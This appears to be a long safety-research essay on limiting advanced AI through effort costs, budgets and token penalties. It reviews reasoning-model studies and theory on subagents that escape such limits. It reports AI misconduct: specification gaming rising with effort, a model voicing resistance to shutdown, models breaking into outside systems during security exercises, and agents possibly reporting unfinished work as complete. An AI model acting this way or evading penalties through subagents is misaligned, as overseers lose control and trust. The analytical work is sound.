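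Limits might also help when designers describe a goal badly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed version of what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless the flawed version contains an astronomical amount of information. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can pursue a flawed goal and still improve on the present. But an effort cost only makes the AGI less inclined to use its capabilities, without removing any of them, so the theorem supports limiting an AGI more than it supports using effort costs to do so.

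### Five settings

The models in the previous sections suggest five things a designer could adjust. The table shows the likely effect of raising each one or, for the give-up rule, making it stricter. These effects are inferred from models of animals, and no one has measured them in a brain-like AGI.

| Setting | Starting | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary cost signal | Fewer costly goals, once the AGI has learned the new costs | Lower, if working faster costs more | Shorter, if costs add up during the work |
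| Weight on costs relative to benefits | Fewer costly goals | Lower, if working faster costs more | Shorter |
| Assumed average reward rate | Fewer low-value goals | Higher | Shorter |
| Threshold for committing | Fewer goals | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Give-up rule | No direct effect | No direct effect | Shorter |

The shape of the primary cost signal matters as much as its size. A designer who wants the AGI to start a job and later stop could use a cost curve, such as a parabola, in which each hour adds more effort cost than the last.

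The weight on costs should probably apply to effort alone. *A molecular insight into the dissociable regulation of associative learning and motivation* models mice that lack a protein called neuroligin-1, using one weight for everything good and another for everything bad. The second weight covers physical effort and, in some tasks, the unpleasantness of being in water. If a designer raised a weight like this to make an AGI lazier, the AGI would also become more averse to everything else it disliked.

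It is also hard to know how large the weight should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem for a penalty on side effects by adjusting the weight while the system runs, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. A designer could try something similar for effort, but would first have to define a violation, such as working for more than a day without asking.

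Raising the assumed average reward rate, R, makes an agent work faster and quit sooner. A designer could cancel the increase in speed by raising the cost of speed, C, in proportion. In Niv and colleagues' model, quadrupling both leaves the best amount of time to spend on an action unchanged but quadruples the action's lowest possible cost. The agent would then refuse much more work without speeding up the work it accepts.

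A higher threshold for committing to goals could make the AGI more persistent with the ones it accepts. Under Rubicon's give-up rule, an agent is less likely to quit when it expects a larger benefit. If only the most promising goals passed the threshold, the AGI would rarely commit to a goal but would be harder to stop once it did.

The give-up rule has the most direct effect on persistence, but in Rubicon it applies only to short goals, such as writing the next paragraph, so an AGI could abandon one paragraph after another and still spend years on the book. To limit the whole project, the designer would need a running total of effort costs that doesn't reset when a new short goal begins.

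The weight on costs also has to apply after the AGI commits to a goal. If a committed AGI cared mostly about finishing, as O'Reilly and colleagues propose for the brain, a weight that made it careful about choosing goals might hardly affect how it pursued them.

### Energy, computation, time, actions or resources

A designer can't simply copy the brain's measure of mental effort because, as Otto and colleagues explain, it is unclear how the effort cost arises. The designer has to choose what to penalize, and every choice leaves something out.

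| Charge | What it discourages | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Large physical projects and heavy computing | Low-energy actions with large effects |
| Computation | Long searches and complicated plans | Physical work, and thinking done by others |
| Elapsed time | Slow plans and endless checking | Using many machines at once |
| Number of actions | Long sequences of steps | The size of each action, and the thinking between actions |
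| Resources acquired | Stockpiling money, machines or influence | Unlimited work with what the AGI already has |

A comment on the forum post *Laziness in AI* gives an example of how a penalty on energy use could steer an AI. An AI that values smiles could say something friendly to everyone, or it could wire up their facial muscles to hold a permanent smile. The wiring would take much more energy, so the penalty favors the friendly words. This works because the harmful plan happens to need more energy. Other harmful plans, such as persuading someone to do something terrible, might take no more energy than a pleasant conversation.

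In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022), Megan Kinniment leans toward penalizing an agent for the computation it uses. She points out that researchers can already do this in neural networks, for example with Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, in which a network controls how long it computes and training penalizes it for taking longer. It is harder to decide whose computation to count. The penalty should cover thinking that the agent delegates to another program, but not all the thinking that humans will ever do. It is also hard to penalize choosing a plan without penalizing carrying it out, so the agent would tend to prefer simple plans.

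Linda Linsefors, who proposed a time penalty in 2019, prefers to penalize physical time rather than computing steps. Physical time covers both thinking and acting, and it still counts when the agent hands its work to someone else. But if the penalty depends only on physical time, the AGI should prefer running a thousand machines for one hour to running one machine for a thousand hours.

*On Regularised Utility Functions* suggests penalizing speed instead. The designer decides how many seconds a job should take and sharply penalizes anything faster, which might give people time to check what the AI is doing. The two penalties have opposite effects on intensity, so a designer could combine them to keep the AGI close to an intended schedule.

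Actions are easy to count but hard to define, because launching a program that runs for a year could be one action or millions. An AGI penalized for each action would have good reason to make each one do as much as possible.

To limit the resources an AGI acquires, a designer could borrow from research on side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an action for substantially changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Acquiring a data center should incur a large penalty because it would greatly change what an AGI could do. The penalty might be close to zero if the AGI only recounted paperclips forever with the same scanner.

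### How long to search for a better plan

Kinniment compares planning to a slot machine that sells tickets. Each ticket costs c and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best one, for a prize equal to its number. A ticket stands for a possible plan, and c is the cost of thinking of the plan and evaluating it.

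Suppose the player's best ticket so far is u. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − u. If it does, the new number is equally likely to be anywhere between u and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − u)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more ticket:

expected gain = (1 − u)² / 2

The player should stop once c is at least as large as this gain. Setting them equal and solving for u gives the stopping point:

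u = 1 − √(2c)

If a ticket costs 0.02, the player should stop at the first number of 0.8 or higher. One ticket in five is that good, so this takes five tickets on average. The last ticket is worth 0.9 on average and the five tickets cost 0.1, so the player gains 0.8 on average. If a ticket costs 0.005, the stopping point rises to 0.9 and the average number of tickets to ten. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy any, because an average ticket is worth only 0.5.

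The player appears to settle for a good enough plan, but is still maximizing prize money minus costs. A simple satisficer, by contrast, accepts any result above a fixed standard. As *soft optimizer* points out, an agent that needs a 95% chance of producing one pink car may also accept a plan that gives it a 99.999999% chance, however extreme the plan is. It might even accept replacing itself with a maximizer. Kinniment suggests that an agent that counts thinking as an effort cost may have less reason to change how it decides, because stopping early already serves its goals.

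*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) builds a similar cost into agents that plan by gradual improvement. Each agent subtracts the cost of planning from its payoff and stops when the next bit of planning would cost more than it gains. The paper proves that this is the best stopping rule for an agent if planning costs rise at a steady or increasing rate and the other agents' actions stay the same.

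Kinniment's formula also shows how much the stopping point depends on the stakes, although her post doesn't work through this case. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 100 and a ticket still costs 0.02. The player should now hold out for at least 98, which takes 50 tickets on average, so raising the stakes a hundredfold makes the search ten times as long.

The length of the search also depends on how much the possible plans vary in value. Suppose tickets are still worth 0.5 on average, but their values have no upper limit and larger values are exponentially rarer. If each ticket costs 0.02, the player should buy about 25, five times as many as before. An effort cost set using ordinary tasks could therefore allow a much longer search on a task where a few plans are far better than the rest.

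### Proposals for a lazy AI

*Laziness in AI* notes that lazy people don't try to take over the world but are often willing to answer questions. It proposes that at any time, half of an AI's remaining utility should depend on not working too hard in the next hour. An AI that didn't work too hard would secure 50% of its total utility after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

These shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the task itself. Suppose the designer reserves 10% for a task that takes one hour of hard work. Working in the first hour would then sacrifice 45% of the total utility, in the second 22.5%, in the third 11.25% and in the fourth about 5.6%, so the task isn't worth doing until the fourth hour. But the sacrifice keeps halving, so unless the task has a deadline, the AI does better the longer it waits. The penalty also becomes negligible within a day, so a lasting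 limit would need a penalty that didn't fade.

#### Linsefors's time penalty

Linsefors starts with a goal whose value has an upper limit, and measures success at a time T that the AI chooses. The AI maximizes:

U(T) − λT

U(T) is how well the world meets the goal at time T, measured from when the AI starts thinking, and λ is the penalty per unit of time, which the engineer sets. Suppose U(T) is 100 × T/(T + 1), with T in hours, so each hour adds less than the one before. With a penalty of 4 per hour, the AI should stop after 4 hours, when U is 80. With a penalty of 1 per hour, it should stop after 9 hours, when U is 90.

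An engineer could set a fixed deadline instead, but would have to know in advance when further work stops being useful. Under Linsefors's proposal, the AI works that out. A run still has a maximum length, equal to the range of U divided by λ. In the example, this is 25 hours with the higher λ and 100 hours with the lower one.

One commenter objected that the AI still searches for the best combination of plan and stopping time, so its thinking isn't mild. The time spent thinking counts toward T, but this limits the search only if the AI can choose how long to think, a choice that Kinniment's approach makes explicit.

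Linsefors also worries about what happens after T. If the AI isn't certain that T has passed, it may keep acting as though it hasn't, because its actions can affect its score only if time remains. She suggests rewarding the AI for being off at time T. To define "off", she imagines showing a person the state of the world and asking whether the AI and all its successors have shut down.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and makes a quick, graceful shutdown the AI's top objective, so the AI does the useful task only if it can't shut down. Linsefors's AI, by contrast, would have a reason to finish its work first. The paper warns that an AI previously trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone the shutdown until it had also done the task.

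#### Aiming at a target

Aspiration-based agents try to hit a target instead of scoring as high as possible. SatisfIA, a research project on such agents, gives the example of an agent shopping for apples. It can walk to the market and be sure of arriving, or take public transit and have a two-in-three chance of getting there before closing time. Once there, it can buy three apples or six.

A maximizer would walk and buy six. An agent with a target of four apples on average could walk, then buy three apples two-thirds of the time and six otherwise. It could also take public transportation and always buy six. Many policies can hit the same target, and in SatisfIA the agent is meant to use this freedom to choose a safer one.

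The project proves that an agent with an accurate model of the world can achieve any average outcome between the lowest and the highest it could reach. But an acceptable average can include terrible outcomes. An agent with a target for the world's temperature could meet it on average by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway warming. The agent therefore needs further safety criteria, such as limits on how much it changes its surroundings.

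A target such as getting exactly four apples limits the result but not the effort, which could be enormous if the market were hard to reach. A designer could add effort as one of the criteria for choosing among policies that hit the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) allows targets on several measures at once without combining them into a single value, so effort could also have its own target range.

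SatisfIA only partly fits a brain-like AGI because it assumes that people write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the agent learns. A brain-like AGI would learn many of the values it bases its decisions on.

### An internal cost or a hard budget

An internal effort cost is part of the agent's own weighing of costs and benefits, whereas a hard budget is a fixed limit on time, energy or computation enforced from outside it. Suppose an AGI can choose between a quick plan worth 10 that takes two hours and a thorough plan worth 12 that takes nine. With an internal cost of 0.5 per hour, the quick plan is worth 9 and the thorough one 7.5, so the AGI chooses the quick plan and stops after two hours.

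Now suppose that the AGI faces no penalty for using time, but the operators will switch it off after eight hours. If the AGI doesn't know this, it starts the thorough plan and is still an hour from finishing when they switch it off. The time budget cuts the plan short without improving it. If the AGI does know, it chooses the quick plan, but it then has six hours left and no reason not to use them, so it might recount its paperclips.

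A budget can shape an agent's plans if the agent knows about it, but only by ruling out plans that exceed it. An internal effort cost makes the agent prefer the shorter of two plans even when both fit within the budget.

A hard budget limits the worst case better than a price does. At a price of 0.02 per ticket, Kinniment's player buys five on average but has about a 1% chance of needing more than 20. A budget of 20 tickets would rule that out. As long as the operators could enforce it, the budget would hold even if the prizes became a thousand times larger, whereas the same price would deter the player less as the prizes grew. But if tickets were free, a player with a budget of 20 would nearly always buy all 20. A designer could combine the two, so that the price ends most searches early and the budget stops the rest at 20 tickets.

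*On Regularised Utility Functions* argues that an AI is unlikely to try to remove an internal effort cost, because the cost is part of what the AI wants, though it might try to evade an outside attempt to slow it down. The post accepts that the AI would still look for ways to reduce the cost without doing less. It also argues that an internal cost fails safely if it is set too high, because the AI then does nothing. A budget that is too small can instead leave a job half finished, which could be worse than never starting it.

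### Where the setting would sit in a brain-like design

In Byrnes's model of the brain, the learning subsystem continually generates thoughts, including plans. Learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, estimate what each thought would lead to in terms that hardwired circuits can use, such as pain or a sweet taste. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with its own signals to score how good the thought is. Good thoughts persist and can guide action, while bad ones are replaced.

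An effort limit would have parts in both subsystems. A meter in the steering subsystem would produce the primary cost signal, and a Thought Assessor would learn to predict that signal, providing the learned cost estimate. The weight on costs would be a number in the steering subsystem's formula. This placement is an inference, though Byrnes does discuss giving an AGI drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to predict stock prices correctly, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*.

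Byrnes claims that designers could change such weights at any moment and that the AGI's desires would change immediately. He compares this to nausea, which instantly makes cake and any plan to eat it unappealing. He thinks the ability to redirect an AGI instantly will be as important as responsive steering in a car, but he isn't sure exactly how designers should use it.

If he is right, changing the weight would affect the AGI's choices sooner than changing the meter would. Suppose an AGI predicts that a plan has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, and the weight is 1, so the plan is worth 7. Quadrupling the weight makes the plan worth −2, and the AGI drops it immediately. If the designer instead makes the meter report four times the cost, the AGI still predicts a cost of 3 at first. With a learning rate of 0.4, its estimate rises to 6.6 after one attempt, 8.8 after two and 10.1 after three.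 It then drops the plan because the predicted cost exceeds the benefit.

A new weight takes effect immediately only if the AGI predicts costs and benefits separately. Verguts and colleagues' network stores only the difference between them. If an AGI had stored only the total of 7, a new weight wouldn't change that number until the AGI tried the plan again. Brains may use both methods. In Rubicon, the ACC layer predicts costs, but the prelimbic layer learns to combine them with benefits. Changing the weight in such a system might have some effect at once and the rest after relearning.

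If a designer changed how heavily an AGI weighs effort, its habits would probably change last. It could reconsider its plans immediately and still run through old routines. Seth Herd, who spent years building brain models with O'Reilly's group, distinguishes habits from decisions that use predicted outcomes and from plans built around an explicit goal. His example of a habit is opening the fridge as he walks past, even when he isn't hungry. He adds that with enough experience, this habit can come to depend on hunger. A designer could therefore vary the weight on effort during training, so that the AGI's habits came to depend on it too.

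Telling the AGI that effort now costs more might not be enough. Byrnes argues that the brain's learned predictors respond strongly to direct experience but not to hearsay. He has never taken cocaine, and the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent, even though he is confident that it would cause intense feelings. An AGI that had read about its new meter might likewise understand the change and go on making the same plans.

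The meter should also report effort costs promptly. Byrnes's rule of thumb is that the brain assigns credit or blame to whatever thought is active when a signal arrives. If an AGI received the cost signal for its computation only once a day, it might learn to dislike whatever it was thinking about when the signal arrived.

Designers could also read the output of a separate effort predictor. Byrnes calls such readings "ersatz interpretability", a crude substitute for understanding what the AGI is thinking. Before the AGI committed to a plan, the designers could see how much effort it expected the plan to take and require human approval above a certain level. That check would be only as reliable as the AGI's prediction, and Byrnes considers it an open question whether people could trust such readings from a very powerful AGI.

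## What do effort controls in current AI systems show?

People have tested effort controls on language models, which, unlike brain-like AGI, have no steering subsystem and no primary cost signal for energy or time. Most of these controls act on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so its token count is a rough measure of how much it thinks. Developers can make a model use fewer tokens without losing much accuracy, but there is far less evidence that this also makes a model stop at a sensible point when it is acting in the world.

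### Charging for tokens during training

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward and changes so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely. The simplest way to discourage long answers is to subtract a price for each token:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the penalty for using tokens. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and a model solves a problem 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens, 75% with 2,000 and 80% with 4,000. Its average rewards are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40, so training should push it toward 2,000 tokens. If the penalty were a fifth as large, 4,000 tokens would give the highest average reward. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, it should answer at once.

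This resembles the cost of thinking in Kinniment's ticket game, except that it applies only during training. Afterward nothing is subtracted, and the model keeps a learned tendency to write answers of a certain length. That tendency is closer to a habit than to a cost that the agent weighs when it chooses a plan.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, tested a variant that penalizes missing a target length. They started with a small reasoning model and a set of 40,000 math problems, and added an instruction to each problem to think for a certain number of tokens. The reward was:

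reward = correctness − α × |target − tokens|

With α set to 0.0003, a correct answer that misses a 2,000-token target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. A model that finds the answer early therefore earns more if it keeps writing toward the target, whereas an effort cost would favor stopping.

They then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the target as a ceiling:

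reward = correctness × (0.5 + α × (target − tokens)), with the bracket kept between 0 and 1

If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens under the ceiling and 0.2 when it is 1,000 over. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. So, unlike the simple length penalty, this rule doesn't reward the model for giving up sooner on a problem it can't solve.

On math problems, the first version's average length was within about 3% of the target, though individual answers typically missed by about 18%. On other subjects, the average was off by 20% to 40%. L1-Max matched the accuracy of a version trained without any length rule. On four math tests, it averaged 46.2% with about 720 tokens per answer, while the non-reasoning model it descended from averaged 41.0% with about 750.

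Aggarwal and Welleck also compared their L1 models with S1, a method that imposes a hard budget by cutting off the reasoning when the tokens run out. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the L1 models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher. S1 often stopped in the middle of an argument, like the AGI in the previous section that starts a nine-hour plan without knowing that it has only eight. Part of the gap also arose because only the L1 models had trained on short answers.

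Words associated with self-correction and checking were about half as frequent in 512-token answers as in 4,096-token ones. The difference may not matter on a math test that someone else marks, but it could matter for an agent acting alone, which may have nobody else to catch its mistakes.

Other developers have since used similar penalties. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with both L1 rewards and ceilings of up to 16,384 tokens. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound had a slightly higher peak accuracy with a penalty on overthinking (77.1%) than without it (76.5%). The penalized model used only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning at that peak.

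*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) helps explain why cutting tokens can lower accuracy so little. Extra computation works best when it produces different, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Otherwise it may only add repetition or more wrong reasoning, which a penalty on token use can remove without lowering accuracy.

These experiments measure how long a model thinks before giving an answer that someone can check. Nothing else happens while it thinks, so they provide little evidence about how long an agent would pursue a goal.

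### The effort settings that developers sell

Commercial effort settings cover more than thinking. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects every token a model produces, including its tool calls, which are the commands it uses to search, run programs or edit files. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also affects how far a model gets through a task before checking in with the user. The two guides describe these typical differences:

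| | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Shorter, and sometimes none on simple problems | More frequent and longer |
| Tool calls | Fewer, with several operations combined | More |
| Explanation | Acts without a preamble and confirms briefly | Explains the plan first and summarizes changes in detail |
| Checking | Less | Reads more files, runs tests and double-checks |
| Contact with the user | Asks for missing context | Works longer before checking in |

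The last row is encouraging for someone who wants to limit an agent, because low effort brings the agent back to a person sooner. The rows on explanation and checking are less encouraging, because the agent gives less warning of what it is about to do and is less likely to notice a mistake. An effort setting that reduces everything at once therefore also reduces the work that makes an agent safer.

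Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." A model at low effort still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at high effort. Developers can separately set a hard limit on total output and give the model an advisory token budget for a whole task. On some models, they can also change the effort level mid-conversation. This is the nearest commercial equivalent to Byrnes's proposal to change the weight on costs while an AGI is running. However, a new effort level changes how the model responds to a request and may not change what it values.

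An effort level does not correspond to a fixed amount of thinking. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Claude Sonnet 5. Capability at a given level also changes between generations, and Claude Fable 5 at lower settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. A rule requiring agents to run at low effort would therefore allow them to do more with each new model.

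Raising effort has diminishing returns. On Claude Fable 5.2, the high setting already provides most of the gain in capability, and the max setting often adds only a little more at a higher price. On some simpler tasks, the max setting made an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, overthink.

OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an effort slider in August 2026. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because that reflects most use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. Each choice suits its purpose, but safety scores from one setting can't show whether the same model behaves worse when a user moves the slider up.

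### Does more thinking make behavior worse?

The clearest recent comparison of effort levels concerns specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal rules of a task in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), every model exploited such loopholes more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the overall effect was weak and varied between test environments. Some increase would be expected, because a longer search has more chances to find a loophole.

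Training seems to affect specification gaming more than effort settings do. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Lowering the effort setting of a model that already looks for loopholes may reduce specification gaming slightly, but it doesn't remove the tendency.

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial questions surrounded by distractions. A typical prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time when the researchers asked for much more reasoning.

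In a second version, Gema and colleagues did not set how long the models reasoned. They sampled five answers to each question and compared shorter answers with longer ones. When the questions contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already going wrong may write more. The researchers also designed these tasks to produce failures. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

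The safety results are more mixed than the main finding suggests. One multiple-choice test asked models how they felt about people switching them off. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. With 15 such tests and several models, a few apparent trends could easily arise by chance.

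The answers also show only what a model writes about being switched off, which may not predict what it would do. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 more often described a preference for continuing, but it also often questioned whether that preference was real. This result is a good reason to test safety at several effort levels, but it is poor evidence that a per-token penalty would make an agent easier to stop.

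### Quitting too early and continuing too long

Low effort can make an agent stop before it has finished. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early at low effort when it has long instructions to follow. The warning gives no rates, and it is unclear whether the model tells the user what it left undone. If it reports unfinished work as complete, the user may be worse off than with an agent that refused to start.

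Agents also keep working when further work is useless. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that the longest answers tended to try every possible arrangement and second-guess earlier deductions, much like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi discusses Anthropic's explanation that the model loses time to unproductive self-checking and does more than a task requires, and he suspects that too high an effort setting was partly to blame. But he also describes the model idling for eight hours of a 24-hour study, so the same agent can both overwork and stop working.

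Models can also fail on long tasks by losing track of their goal. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, cites Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then got stuck in loops of irrelevant behaviour and rarely recovered. An agent in such a loop is still working but no longer pursuing its goal, so its running time would be a misleading measure of persistence.

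More effort doesn't necessarily prevent these failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort rather than max effort.

The most serious evidence of excessive persistence comes from security exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning that they tended to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, but found no sign of goals beyond the exercise. One model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, though it usually continued when the researchers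 reran parts of the episode. Another broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A rule for when to give up would therefore also require a way for the agent to quit.

### Do models stop when they have enough?

The mice in Sleezer and colleagues' experiment stopped working for water once they had probably drunk enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would stop in a similar way. At each of 100 steps, a model saw the current level of a resource and chose how much to consume, aiming to keep the level near a target. Random changes also pushed the level up or down. Consuming raised the level, and the model could lower it only by waiting, so the right choice above the target was to consume nothing.

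Both models mostly succeeded with one resource. With two independent resources, each with its own target, they often started well and then consumed far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 301 units over the target for the second resource when it took another 15. By step 99 it was taking 325 at a time and was 10,984 units over.

A penalty on each token would hardly have increased as the model's consumption grew more than twentyfold. The model answered with two numbers at each step, and writing "325" takes about as many tokens as writing "15", so its token use stayed low. Penalizing thinking does not limit the size of each action.

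A penalty on consumption would target the right quantity, but it might not have worked either, because a penalty can limit an agent only if the agent responds to it. At every step, the models already received a reward that fell as they overshot the target, and they kept consuming.

In another task with two resources, more of each was always better, but with diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to keep the two in balance. The models often pursued only one instead. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku took only the first resource from step 11 until the end. Pihlakas and colleagues report that telling the models to balance the two improved their performance considerably, although some runs still failed.

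The researchers suspect that the models copied the pattern of their own recent answers, or fell back on a tendency to maximize learned in training. The first idea would be easy to test because the models didn't need the earlier answers they saw at each step. An experimenter could remove those answers and check whether the runaway consumption stopped.

Some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give selected examples but no overall failure rate, and both models are far behind current ones. The experiment shows that a model can meet one target while far exceeding another, but it can't show how common the problem is today.

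### What a token price has been shown to control

Good evidence shows that a length penalty can control how much a model writes before it answers a checkable question, often with little loss of accuracy. Developers' descriptions suggest that lower effort settings in commercial models also reduce tool use, checking and how long the model works before it contacts the user. None of these studies has shown that penalizing tokens controls when an agent abandons a goal, how large its actions are or whether it stops when it has enough.

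Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a task with no permitted solution and varying only the effort setting. They would record when it quit, whether it admitted failure and whether it broke any rules first. Anthropic has already built a simulated exercise of this kind. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models acted harmfully in about 30%. Running the exercise at every effort level would show whether a lower setting makes an agent quit sooner or makes it check less before it does something harmful.

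It would also help to penalize different kinds of effort separately. A developer could penalize an agent for each new attempt at a task but not for checking its work or asking permission. Current effort settings mostly combine these because developers offer them to save time and money. Whether customers would accept a limit that made a product less useful is a separate question.

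## What could go wrong with an AGI limited by effort costs?

An effort cost gives an AGI a reason to do less work itself, but not necessarily to get less done. It could build a machine to do the work, or finish sooner by skipping safety checks. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the case against effort costs is mostly theoretical. Language models provide some evidence, mainly about shortcuts.

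### Building a harder worker

The Arbital article *Mild Optimization* describes how a clever enough person might lazily build an AGI because that takes less effort than doing everything themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone who hates unnecessary work and sees a chance to build a servant that will do it all forever. Even someone who didn't mind work much might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

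Suppose a job is worth 50 to an AGI and takes 100 units of effort, each with an effort cost of 1. Doing the job itself would have a net value of −50, so the AGI would refuse. But if it could build a helper with 10 units of effort, and the helper's work didn't count as the AGI's own effort, the net value would be 40. The effort cost would then lead the AGI to give the job to a machine that has no such limit.

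A hard limit on the AGI's own computation has the same weakness. Stuart Armstrong points out in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that an AI restricted to a certain number of computer cycles can use them to create a subagent without that limit, and switching off the original AI then achieves little.

The argument assumes that a capable helper takes little effort to build. An AGI that had to invent one from scratch might find that harder than doing the job itself. It could copy itself, but an exact copy would have the same effort cost. But in a design like Byrnes's, the weight on effort is a number in the steering subsystem, so an AGI that could edit its copy might remove the cost just by setting that number to zero.

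### Charging for delegated effort

The obvious reply is to count the helper's effort as the AGI's own. If the helper also needs 100 units, the total effort is 110 units and the AGI refuses the job.

This can work in a closed system that records everything its agents do. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a controller for a team of AI agents. Each time an agent finishes, the controller predicts whether the remaining agents would improve accuracy enough to justify the delay, and can stop the work there.

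Even in such a system, the designer can easily choose a measure that misses most of the work. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a language model that splits a task among subagents working at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the model's training allowed up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. According to Prompting Guide, the training measured work in critical steps, roughly the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. If 100 subagents each take 15 steps in parallel, they take 1,500 steps in total, but the longest chain is only 15. This measure is sensible for developers who want fast answers, but as an effort limit it would leave 99% of the subagents' work uncounted in this example.

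Kimi K2.5 is also weak evidence against the idea that AI systems delegate whenever they can. Its developers added a reward for starting subagents because the model otherwise tended to revert to doing everything in sequence. But they did not penalize the model for its own effort, so it had less to gain from delegating than an AGI limited by effort costs would.

An AGI could also lower its effort cost by splitting its work among copies. If the cost is the square of effort, 10 units of effort have a cost of 100. But if ten copies each do 1 unit and the meter squares each copy's effort separately, the total cost is only 10. To prevent this, the designer would have to add up all the copies' effort before squaring it.

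Outside a closed system, the designer also has to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. If the definition is too narrow, the AGI can use whatever the definition leaves out without the effort counting against it. If it is too broad, the effort of building a bridge might count against the AGI because it answered an engineer's question, so it would do better not to answer.

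In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong argues that any imperfect definition of a subagent gives an AI a reason to build subagents that fall outside it. One possible rule is that nobody may continue the AI's work if it is destroyed. The AI could then create powerful subagents that carefully undo their own influence if that happens.

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives an example of attainable utility, the kind of penalty that a designer might use to limit the resources an AGI acquires. A robot's goal is to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Special squares along the way would give it the power to teleport, so the designer penalizes any change in how quickly it could gain that power. To avoid the penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest special square. Then Armstrong lets it build a second robot. The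 penalty refers only to the first robot, which can stand still while the second walks to a special square, teleports and presses the button. Building the second robot is worthwhile whenever it saves at least three turns of walking.

This example is constructed, but it shows exactly how a penalty on one agent can fail to restrain another with the same goal. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong wrote that he suspected the general problem of identifying subagents was unsolvable. *Mild Optimization* suggests allowing an AGI to build a successor only if the successor is at least as mild. This rule would be good, but it requires measuring mildness, which no one can do.

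### Satisficers, quantilizers and self-modification

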